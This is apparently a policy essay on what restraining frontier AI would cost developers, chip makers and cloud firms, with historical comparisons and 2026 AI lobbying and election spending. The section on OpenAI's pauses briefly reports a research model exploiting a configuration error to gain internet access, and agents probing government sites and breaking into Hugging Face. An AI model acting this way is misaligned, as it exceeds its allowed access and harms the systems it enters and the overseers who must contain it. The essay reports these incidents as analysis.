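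If the same percentages apply to OpenAI, $550 billion to $710 billion of its $852 billion value depends on future models. The amount that depends on future models would then be about $1.7 trillion to $2.2 trillion for the two developers combined.

A cap would also save developers money, because they would stop paying for ever larger training runs. An anonymous analysis, *Private Company Research Note*, puts Anthropic's 2025 training costs at $4.1 billion, on revenue of $4.5 billion. Its figures imply total costs of about $9.7 billion before depreciation, of which training made up about 42 per cent. The profit margins in the table assume that this spending stops.

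### Chip makers, cloud companies and lenders

A training cap would hurt Nvidia even if people used AI more, because developers could switch their training chips to serving customers instead of buying new ones. They already have customers waiting. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). If training takes 42 per cent of the industry's computing, switching all of it would let use grow by about 70 per cent before the industry needed more chips.

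Nvidia's sales would then depend on how quickly old chips wear out. Suppose AI server sales were $240 billion in 2025, half of the $479 billion forecast for 2026. If servers last six years, as Alphabet expects, replacing a sixth of those two years' purchases would cost $120 billion a year, or a quarter of the 2026 forecast. Nvidia's value might therefore fall by 75 per cent, or $2.7 trillion. If growing use of existing models kept sales at half the 2026 forecast, the loss would be $1.8 trillion. Under a full halt, Nvidia could sell chips only for games, scientific computing and other non-AI uses. If those account for 5 to 15 per cent of its value, it would lose $3.1 trillion to $3.4 trillion.

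The equipment cloud companies have already bought gives a rough lower limit on the profits they expect. They invested $700 billion to $930 billion in AI in 2025 and 2026, about 65 per cent of it in servers and networks. If servers and networks lose a sixth of their value each year, they have lost about 14 per cent on average so far. Together with the buildings, they are now worth $640 billion to $850 billion.

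A cap would leave this equipment in use, but spare training capacity might push down the price of computing. A loss of 10 to 30 per cent of the remaining value would be $60 billion to $250 billion. For a full halt, the low estimate is a loss of about $350 billion, which assumes that companies could find other work for a quarter of the servers and that the buildings would lose a quarter of their value. The high estimate is about $680 billion, which assumes that the servers would become worthless and the buildings would lose half their value.

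A halt could also leave cloud companies with unpaid bills. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic has promised to spend far more on computing than it holds in cash, and its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Published totals for its commitments range from $441 billion (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) to the company's later figure of $895.4 billion. Anthropic's cash would cover between a quarter and a half of the total, and cloud companies might never collect the rest if a halt ended its revenue.

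Most lenders to the large cloud companies would probably get their money back, because those companies have other profitable businesses. Lenders who rely on the value of the chips are more exposed. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) describes a reported chip lease of about $36 billion for Anthropic, which its arrangers were dividing among investors. After two years the chips might be worth $24 billion in normal use, but very little if nobody could run AI models on them.

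### The estimates together

A safety review mostly postpones profits. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a three-month delay lowers their present value by 2.4 per cent and a six-month delay by 4.7 per cent:

Low: $1,680 billion × 2.4 per cent = **$40 billion**

High: $2,160 billion × 4.7 per cent = **$100 billion**

If every model came out six months late, the loss would happen only once, because the whole series would run six months behind. Training would continue, so Nvidia and the cloud companies might lose nothing. If chip buyers also waited six months to expand, Nvidia would lose 4.7 per cent of $2.7 trillion, or about $130 billion.

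| Stake at risk, $ billion | Safety review | Training cap | Full halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 40–100 | 1,680–2,160 | 2,290 |
| Nvidia | 0–130 | 1,800–2,700 | 3,060–3,420 |
| Cloud companies' AI equipment and buildings | About 0 | 60–250 | 350–680 |
| **Total** | **40–230** | **3,540–5,110** | **5,700–6,390** |

The table has no separate row for lenders because that would count the same loss twice. The totals are too low in that they leave out other chip makers, power companies and the profits cloud companies hope to earn from data centres they have not yet built. They are too high if investors have overestimated AI's future profits.

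The estimates for the cap and the halt also assume the restriction is permanent. Scher and colleagues want their cap to last only until developers can proceed safely. If the cap ended after ten years and the postponed profits then arrived in full, the two developers would lose 61 per cent of the value of their future models, or $1.0 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

The choice between a cap and a halt would matter much more to customers than to shareholders. Businesses account for about 85 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. Under a cap, these customers could carry on as before. A halt would force them to redo work that now relies on AI, and nobody has measured what that would cost. Barnett wants a cap to leave existing models running, partly because this would reduce the material and political drawbacks.

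### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that this was OpenAI's second halt in three months.

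OpenAI has not said what the September pause cost, but its 2025 costs allow a rough estimate. They were $34 billion, or $93 million a day, which comes to about $1 billion over the 11 days of the pause. If training made up 42 per cent of that, as in the estimate for Anthropic, the pause idled about $430 million of spending. The figure would be higher if OpenAI's costs have risen since 2025, as they probably have. It would be lower if OpenAI used some of the chips for customers, as it could have, and because the pause covered only its most capable models. Even $1 billion would be little more than 0.1 per cent of the company's value.

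The delay may have mattered more than the idle chips. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said that pausing was a competitive disadvantage and argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals. A review that covered every developer would avoid most of that loss.

The earlier halt followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but again gave no figure.

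On 28 September, OpenAI also postponed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This is close to what a safety review would do, except that the company made the decision itself.

Permanent safeguards could cost more than any of these delays. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitors. Serving Anthropic's models to customers now costs about $56 of every $100 in revenue. If a regulator required such monitoring for all customer use of those models, adding 20 per cent would raise that cost to $67 and cut the gross margin from 44 to 33 per cent. PitchBook calculated that a margin below 35 per cent would make Anthropic worth 70 to 81 per cent less than $965 billion.

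That is a severe case, because OpenAI's requirement covers training, tests and use of its most capable models with tools, not every customer's question. If all developers had to pay for monitoring, they could also pass some of the cost on to customers. But the example suggests companies may care more about the conditions a regulator attaches to approval than about waiting a few months for it.

There seems to be no published estimate of what a pause lasting months or years would cost companies or financial markets. OpenAI's pauses are a poor guide, because investors expected training to resume soon and customers could keep using its existing models.

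### Paying compensation

Full compensation for an AI training cap would be $3.5 trillion to $5.1 trillion, far more than the Multilateral Fund for CFCs or Germany's payments to coal companies. That is half to three-quarters of the roughly $7 trillion the US federal government spends each year.

The federal government could spread the cost of compensation by borrowing the money at 4.5 per cent and repaying it over 20 years. It would then pay $270 billion to $390 billion a year, or 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of current American output. Compensation for a full halt would cost $440 billion to $490 billion a year on the same terms. Compensation for a safety review would be a single payment worth at most about 3 per cent of one year's federal spending.

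Those sums would replace profits that companies only hope to earn. Refunding money already spent would cost far less. Anthropic had used about $10 billion of its investors' money when it filed its accounts, while a cap might destroy $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion of its value. OpenAI's refund would be larger, since it made an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 alone. Paying cloud companies for the lost value of their equipment would add $60 billion to $250 billion under a cap. The total might then be a few hundred billion dollars.

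Refunds of this kind would do little for someone who bought Anthropic shares at November's price. Compensation based on market value would do more, but it would also protect investors from their own mistakes. If AI shares were going to fall by half anyway, taxpayers would be paying for profits that would never have existed.

### Why waiting raises the cost

The amount at risk is growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue was running at $1 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to InterCapital, and reached $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its value rose from $380 billion in February to $1.75 trillion in November, about $150 billion a month, and only a small part of the increase was new cash. Compensating its shareholders in full would have cost far less in February than in November.

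Spending on data centres has a similar effect. The nine large cloud companies that TrendForce follows have AI equipment and buildings worth about $850 billion at the end of 2026. If they spend $1.5 trillion in 2027 and two-thirds of it goes on AI, they will add $1 trillion. Their older servers will lose about $100 billion in value that year and the new ones about $50 billion, which would leave a total of about $1.7 trillion. Delaying a halt by a year would therefore double the value of the assets it could strand.

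Technical progress could also make a cheap restriction ineffective. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today might need between 1,700 and 33,000 in a year. Governments would then have to lower the cap and monitor smaller groups of chips, which would affect more companies.

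A restriction would cost much more if someone trained a model too dangerous to use. Barnett argues that no country could prove to others that it had deleted every copy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run it. Governments would therefore have to control how people used chips as well as how they trained models. If they could not monitor that use reliably, they might have to switch chips off, which would make a cap much more like a full halt.

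Waiting to restrict AI would not raise the cost if the boom ended on its own. A fall in share prices would reduce the stake at once, and it would shrink further as servers aged if nobody replaced them. Governments could also limit the cost by announcing a cap well before it started, so that companies did not build data centres they could not use. But developers might rush to train their largest models before the deadline.

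## Judging how far a large stake blocks restraint

A large stake makes restraint harder, but there is little evidence that it decides the outcome. In a large study of policy fights in Washington, the side with more money won about half the time. In the CFC, leaded-petrol and nuclear cases, the size of the stake mattered less than whether some companies could gain from the restriction and whether the losers could pass on or recover part of their losses. Those conditions are mostly absent in AI. But a safety review of new models would threaten only a small part of the industry's value, so companies have much less reason to fight it than a cap on training.

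### What the theories predict

Olson expected a few companies facing large losses to organise better than a public whose members would each gain a little. In 1971 another American economist, George Stigler, argued that industries often want regulation and shape it to suit themselves, for instance by keeping out new competitors. Both men expected concentrated interests to win, but Stigler's argument suggests that companies will welcome a rule that is profitable for them, whereas Olson's suggests only that they will try to block a costly one.

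Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, sorted environmental rules by who gains and who pays. In what they call a Stiglerian situation, the regulated companies gain and the costs are thinly spread, so the companies lobby for the rule and it tends to last. In an Olsonian situation, a few companies pay and many people gain a little, so the companies fight the rule and it is less stable. Governments can make companies in an Olsonian situation behave more like those in a Stiglerian one by compensating them.

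The CFC business was in an Olsonian situation in 1975, when American producers faced the loss of their spray-can sales. By 1986 it was closer to a Stiglerian one, because DuPont expected to profit from substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe note that fewer than half a dozen major producers shared the gains, while the costs fell on many users. The case is not an independent test of Oye and Maxwell's argument, because they drew on the Montreal Protocol in developing it.

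Leaded petrol fits neither description well. The political scientist James Q. Wilson used "interest group politics" for disputes in which both gains and losses are concentrated, so organised groups fight each other. The 1970s dispute over leaded petrol was of this kind, since car makers needed unleaded fuel for their catalytic converters and additive makers stood to lose their market. In the 1920s no large industry wanted unleaded fuel, and attempts to restrain leaded petrol failed.

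Colgan, Green and Hale, in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, add that how hard owners fight depends on how much of their wealth is at risk. They expect "existential politics" where a policy could wipe out something central to its owner. A coal company that can sell nothing but coal will resist more fiercely than an investment fund that can sell its coal shares. They also expect owners of more valuable assets to have more power. Owners can use their money to lobby, and officials are reluctant to harm an important industry even if nobody lobbies them. Colgan and colleagues call this reluctance structural power.

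The lead-additive makers provide a partial test of whether a larger stake leads to more resistance. Ethyl and Nalco depended on the additive far more than DuPont and PPG did, but all four sued to overturn the federal limits, so a company can sue even when its survival is not at risk. Still, PPG left the business by early 1984, while Ethyl was selling the additive abroad a decade later.

The threat to AI companies depends heavily on the restriction. A safety review would cost Anthropic and OpenAI only a few per cent of their value, while a permanent training cap could destroy most of their value and at least half of Nvidia's. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet have other profitable businesses, so Colgan and colleagues' theory implies that they would resist a cap less fiercely than the developers and Nvidia would.

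The theory also implies that each restriction makes the next one easier, because it shrinks the industry and therefore its power to resist, as happened to the additive makers between 1973 and 1985. Without restrictions, an industry's assets and influence can keep growing. But Colgan and colleagues do not think wealth alone determines policy. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still relatively favourable to climate policy.

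### What a study of 98 policy fights found

Five American political scientists tested whether money determines policy outcomes, using a random sample of 98 issues on which organisations were lobbying the federal government. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes more than 300 interviews and records on over 1,200 organisations. The researchers grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side", and *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (Baumgartner, 2008) counts 214 sides. They recorded who had got what they wanted at the end of one two-year Congress and again at the end of the next.

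They first compared individual organisations. The correlation between an organisation's resources and its success was below 0.10, whether they measured resources by lobbying budget, campaign contributions, staff or members. A correlation of 1 would mean that resources predicted success perfectly, and 0 would mean that they didn't predict it at all. Businesses did slightly better than other groups.

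They then compared the sides on each issue and found that the richest side won 45 to 56 per cent of the time, depending on the measure of resources. Leech and colleagues argue that if money bought influence, the figure should be 60 or 80 per cent.

That comparison rests on 65 issues at most, because the researchers had to leave out 33 of the 98, for example because nobody opposed the proposal or every side got the same result. With so few issues, chance alone could move the result by about 12 percentage points either way, so the study makes a success rate of 80 per cent very unlikely but cannot rule out 60 per cent.

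In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues attribute much of the weak link to rich and poor organisations often fighting on the same side. Telephone companies, for instance, recruited consumer groups to their campaign to abolish a 3 per cent tax on phone bills. Nearly 100 groups backed the proposal, no organised group opposed it, and in May 2000 only two members of the House of Representatives voted against it. It still failed, because the Senate put other business first and the budget surplus then disappeared.

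Most lobbying campaigns for change fail. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) found that 60 per cent of recent campaigns had not changed policy, and that resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. Existing policy had a huge advantage. This helps an industry that nobody has yet restrained, because its opponents have to pass a new law while the industry only has to stop one. Once a law is in place, the same advantage makes it hard for the industry to repeal it.

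The three older industries had a similar record. Utilities and reactor companies outspent their opponents in a 1976 California vote and won by two to one. The additive makers were much richer than the environmental groups that wanted less lead, but they lost in court and gained only a delay.

A study of ordinary policy fights may understate the influence of a few exceptionally powerful companies. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) cites the political scientist Martin Gilens's finding that the positions of an entrenched top tier of groups affect which policies governments adopt. The two findings are compatible, because total spending on opposing sides can cancel out even if a few groups usually get their way. Money can also affect which subjects Congress considers. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think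 tank, the researchers think money assures groups a place in Washington politics, while the issues of the poor are missing from the agenda.

### Why companies spend so little on politics

If money reliably changed laws, companies would probably spend far more on politics than they do. Leech and colleagues put all interest groups' spending on federal lobbying at about $2 billion a year in the mid-2000s, and campaign contributions at about $500 million per election cycle. Colgan and colleagues report that the five largest private oil companies spent more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying. They also cite an estimate that meeting an international climate target could destroy $4 trillion of the fossil fuel industry's assets. The two figures cover different groups of companies, but the annual lobbying spending equals about 0.005 per cent of the possible loss.

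A simple calculation shows how odd this is. The most that a company should pay for a campaign is:

Highest worthwhile spending = loss avoided × increase in the chance of avoiding it

A permanent training cap might cost Nvidia $1.8 trillion to $2.7 trillion. A campaign that lowered the chance of a cap by one percentage point would therefore be worth $18 billion to $27 billion to Nvidia, or at least nine times what all interest groups spent on lobbying each year in the mid-2000s. Lowering the chance by a hundredth of a percentage point would still be worth at least $180 million. In the earlier illustration, DuPont would have lost about $141 million from a CFC phase-out if it had no substitute, so lowering the chance of a phase-out by one percentage point would have been worth about $1.4 million.

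Companies may hold back because they have learned that extra money changes little. AI's enormous stake would then give it less additional influence than one would expect from the sums involved. Companies may also be waiting for one another to pay, since Nvidia, for example, would benefit from a successful campaign that OpenAI funded. Olson's free-rider problem can therefore affect companies as well as the public, although it should be milder where a few companies have most of the money at stake.

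Officials may also already protect the industry without any lobbying. Colgan and colleagues write that fossil fuel companies did little to oppose environmentalists before the late 1990s, because governments knew how much the economy depended on them. Amodei's point about data centres' share of American growth suggests that AI may have the same protection. If so, the industry's size matters a great deal, but counting its lobbying money would miss most of its influence.

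A large economic stake did not fully protect CFCs from restriction. DuPont stressed how much of the economy relied on them, but the government still banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Spray makers could use other gases, so officials could restrict CFCs without destroying most of the businesses that used them.

### Whether a technology can be too valuable to give up

Some people think AI is too valuable for any such comparison to apply. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that societies can delay an overwhelmingly useful technology but cannot give it up. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a financial interest in the conclusion. This is Matthew Barnett, not the Peter Barnett who described the plan for a training cap.

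They think nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, oil, gas or hydroelectric power could replace it at nearly the same cost. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. They also cite the American government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption, which collapsed within five years as the software spread online. Human cloning seems to be an exception, but they argue it would take decades to give a country any advantage. AI could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so a country that refused it would soon fall behind.

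Two of the three, Erdil and Besiroglu, had made a more cautious version of this argument in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They predicted that AI regulation would look more like nuclear arms control than nuclear power regulation, with governments cooperating imperfectly. Their historical example was Britain, which banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got around these rules from the 1780s until Parliament abandoned them in the 1840s. But Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledged that few, if any, past technologies could have raised output tenfold, so there is little history to learn from.

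In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replies that the Mechanize argument cannot be proved wrong, because its supporters can say that any technology people adopted had a decisive advantage and any technology they neglected did not. He mentions the Aztecs, who put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The Mechanize founders could answer him by defining a decisive advantage in advance, for example as a certain increase in output per worker, but they do not.

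Drago's more practical point is that people can create a substitute. For a long time nothing could compete with fossil fuels on price, until government subsidies made wind and solar power competitive. He proposes doing the same with "augmentative" AI, which helps a person do a task without replacing them, and with systems that are extremely capable in one narrow field. People who want to keep their jobs would buy these tools, and the makers would improve them as sales grew. He warns that this has to happen soon, while ordinary people still earn enough to be important customers. Drago has a financial interest too, because Workshop Labs is developing this kind of AI. He admits he can't guarantee that such AI will compete.

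The older cases support parts of both arguments. Nuclear power fits the Mechanize founders' account, since utilities had other ways to make electricity. CFCs fit Drago's better, because the main substitutes were not yet on sale when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and the treaty created the market for them. Having a substitute is not always enough to bring restrictions. Alcohol could already replace lead in petrol in the 1920s, but the industry still avoided national restrictions for half a century.

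None of these cases tests the claim about overwhelming advantages, because no country expected CFCs or leaded petrol to give it a decisive military advantage. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and governments have restrained them to some extent. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that only about ten countries have them, far fewer than could build them, and that nobody has tested a more powerful bomb than the one the Soviet Union exploded in 1961.

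The two sides also disagree less about temporary restraint than their language suggests. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate AI. AI Impacts reports that Matthew Barnett, in an earlier essay, thought existing institutions might manage a 50-year pause in AI research but not a 1,000-year one. It also says most of the historical evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years. A government considering a safety review or a ten-year cap would therefore gain little from knowing whether humanity could give up AI for ever.

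### Value that nobody could collect

Societies have forgone very large benefits. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that cooling the planet through geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only $1 billion to $10 billion, but opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented most research into it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, medical ethics rules stood in the way of deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines, although doing so might have brought vaccines into use more than a month earlier, saving thousands of lives and billions or trillions of dollars.

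AI Impacts doubts that these cases show people resisting temptation, because it is unclear whether anyone could have collected the money. For example, a country that cooled the planet could not charge other countries for the benefit. AI Impacts thinks the incentive for any one company or government may have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion.

The same problem weakens its nuclear example, because utilities would have kept only a small part of the benefits. DuPont, by contrast, could charge for every kilogram of a CFC substitute.

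AI companies can charge for much of what they produce, and investors already own shares whose price reflects the profits they expect. These cases therefore give little reason to think society could forgo AI's value as easily. But the price of those shares depends on a forecast. AI Impacts remarks that policymakers have heard similar promises about other technologies and do not know whether AI will deliver economic growth as soon as its supporters expect.

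Regulators can also stop a valuable product because they get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for rejecting something useful. AI Impacts thinks this encourages them to be cautious even when billions of dollars are at stake. An agency given the power to approve AI models might therefore be much stricter than the politicians who created it expected.

### Which political obstacles could last

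Peter Barnett considers how governments might lose the political ability to restrain AI. He expects AI companies to become richer and to lobby against restraint. Their leaders tend to believe in the technology and could profit enormously from it, and the companies could use AI to influence public opinion. He considers their influence reversible, but thinks society's dependence on AI would be difficult to reverse, because giving it up becomes more disruptive as businesses, armies and households build it into their routines.

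These ratings are his own judgement. The older cases suggest that company influence can fade, but sometimes very slowly. DuPont changed its position on CFCs within about twelve years of the first scientific warning. The makers of leaded petrol controlled most research on its dangers for over four decades.

Dependence on an industry has delayed government restrictions more than it has prevented them. Sweden abandoned its deadline for closing its nuclear reactors, but Germany closed all of its own. American owners kept many CFC chillers running for years after production of the refrigerant stopped.

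Barnett also thinks company influence would make society more dependent on AI. If he is right, even a temporary period of strong lobbying could have lasting effects, by giving AI time to become part of ordinary life.

### A checklist for AI

The theories and cases suggest five conditions that make restraint easier. The table applies them to each industry, and the last column refers mainly to a cap on training.

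| Condition | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents have a substitute to sell | Yes, for the largest producers | Yes for refiners, no for most additive sales | Yes, utilities had other power plants | Mostly fails |
| A large industry gains | Yes, the large producers themselves | Yes, car makers | Perhaps coal and gas suppliers | Unclear |
| The losers can spread or phase in losses | Yes | Yes | Yes, customers and taxpayers shared them | Partly holds |
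| There are few producers | Yes | Yes, four in the United States | Few reactor makers, many utilities | Holds for now |
| Rivalry between states is weak | Commercial rivalry only | Yes | Mostly | Fails |

**A substitute to sell.** Under a cap, developers could keep selling their existing models, but most of the companies' value depends on models they have not yet built. The augmentative and narrow systems Drago describes might make up some of the loss, though nobody has shown that they could replace the profits investors expect from more capable models. A full halt would leave developers with almost nothing to sell. A safety review would only delay sales of the same product by a few months, so developers would not need a substitute.

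**A large industry that gains.** No industry as powerful as the car makers of the 1970s clearly needs a training cap. Companies that make narrow AI tools might benefit, but they are much smaller than the developers and chip makers who would lose. Governments could try to build up an industry that would gain from a cap. In *Existential Politics*, Green makes a similar proposal for climate policy, that governments use tax, finance and trade institutions to create new owners of green assets. As Stigler's theory of regulation would predict, incumbents are more likely to support licensing than a cap, because the leading developers can afford compliance more easily than new competitors can.

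**Losses that companies can spread or phase in.** Gradual limits gave owners of CFC equipment time to replace it and let refiners trade credits for lead in petrol. Early notice of a cap would help cloud companies similarly, but it would help shareholders much less. Most of the loss would be in future profits, so share prices would fall as soon as investors believed the announcement. Pension funds would spread part of that loss across millions of savers, who might each lose too little to campaign. Founders, employees and early investors would each lose far more and could organise easily.

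Only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work at several stages of the AI supply chain. AI Impacts thinks this makes regulation easier, because only a few companies have to coordinate. It also makes it easier for the companies to resist together, as all four additive makers did when they went to court. Peter Barnett warns that enforcement will become harder as smuggling and ordinary sales spread AI chips to more countries.

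Restraint is easier when rivalry between states is weak, although commercial rivalry can also help a treaty. DuPont supported limits on CFCs partly because they would bind its European competitors, and OpenAI has complained that a developer that pauses alone can fall behind. Military rivalry is a greater obstacle, because a government may fear losing a war as well as a market. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He doubts that world leaders would accept similar inspections for AI today, but thinks they might if they came to fear a race to catastrophe.

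A government could start a safety review without a treaty and apply it to every model sold in its market, including foreign ones, just as European companies had to leave CFCs out of the sprays they sold in the United States after 1978. Developers would still object if the review delayed their work while foreign rivals carried on, and military officials might object if it covered models built for their use.

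## Testing the prediction against AI politics in 2025 and 2026

AI companies had a mixed political record in 2025 and 2026, whereas they should have been winning if the size of a stake decided political outcomes. The industry's main campaign group lost the competitive races it entered in November 2026, and Congress has not passed the law the industry wants, which would override state AI rules. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But Congress has also not passed any binding limit on frontier models. The industry spends only 1 to 5 cents on politics for every $100 of capital expenditure.

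### Lobbying in Washington

Clients paid Washington lobbyists almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. The total probably includes some spending by clients outside the AI industry.

Another measure is large technology companies' total spending on lobbying, whether or not it concerns AI. Eleven of them spent $20 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to an analysis by Issue One, a political reform group, reported in Fortune (2026). Issue One also gives second-quarter figures for individual companies.

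| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Spending on lobbying does not follow the size of each company's stake in AI. Nvidia depends almost entirely on AI, yet Meta spent nearly five times as much on lobbying. Nvidia's spending works out to $5 million a year, which would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a permanent training cap by one in 300,000.

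Lobbying spending is rising quickly, though. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by a government watchdog, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Not all of this lobbying is against restraint. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter covered subjects including AI safety standards and export controls.

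### Who paid for the campaigns

Most of the industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums for or against candidates as long as they don't coordinate with them. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single federal law in place of state ones. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

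A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to campaign for stricter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million, and his company, Anthropic, gave $40 million to an allied nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Such a gift can still help a campaign indirectly by freeing other donors' money for elections. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attack candidates they consider too close to the industry.

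The table shows what each side spent for or against federal candidates. The first two totals are Gage's, from Transformer's *About This Tracker* project, which collects Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings. The Meta figure comes from another tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026).

| Side | Spending | Up to |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and its allies | $27.9 million | 6 November |
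| Public First, Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together and their allies | $44.4 million | 6 November |
| Meta's committees | $1.9 million | 22 June |

The industry total looks too low. The second tracker had already counted $26.3 million from Leading the Future by 22 June. The network then spent $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. That makes about $34 million. Federal filings also leave out state races, where super PACs on both sides were spending, according to Chenoweth's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026).

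On either count, the groups that favoured safety rules outspent the industry's groups. This super PAC spending in 2026 contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The election is also a poor test of whether money wins, because the industry's side did not spend more in the races.

Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The network finished the election with more than $20 million unspent, so it did not lose for lack of money.

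### The races

The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. The two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and he lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future was probably outspent, even though the result looks like the industry's clearest win. By early July its committees had spent only $8 million against Democrats nationwide, according to the campaign-finance site Citation Needed, so at least $13 million of the $21.3 million must have supported Bores. Bores told Sledge that the spending had drawn attention to AI.

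After that race, the industry's groups mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Gage's account of the November results follows.

| Group | Races | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | South Carolina (Senate), Montana's 1st district, North Carolina's 1st | Its candidates lost all three |
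| Leading the Future | Safe seats, and Florida's 25th district | Its candidates won |
| Public First, backing Democrats | Four House races | Its candidates won all four |
| Public First, backing Republicans | Four House races and the Nebraska Senate race | Its candidates lost all but Nebraska |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Attacks on ten candidates | All ten lost |

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the AI politics publication Transformer, Hashim (2026) counts only the South Carolina race as competitive. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, identifies it as the network's biggest bet of the general election. FEC records show that the network spent $3.2 million to support the Republican, Darline Graham, while press reports put the total at $4.8 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called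 her "Data Center Darline".

Party explains these results better than AI does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Leading the Future's three losing candidates were all Republicans. Republicans backed by Public First did almost as badly. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. The swing against Republicans also helps explain why all ten targets of the two attack groups lost, since nine of them were Republicans. It cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, who was a Democrat.

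Many of the advertisements appealed to voters on grounds other than AI policy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

Reports of a $250 million defeat for "crypto and AI" can also mislead, because most of the money came from cryptocurrency groups. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that by 4 November the side backed by the two industries' super PACs had lost nine of twelve competitive races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) put cryptocurrency groups' share of the $250 million at about $170 million. That leaves about $80 million for AI groups, close to Gage's total for both sides.

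Voters were clearer about data centres, going against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. *The AI Election* (2026), a study by Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding those companies to account. It found only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024.

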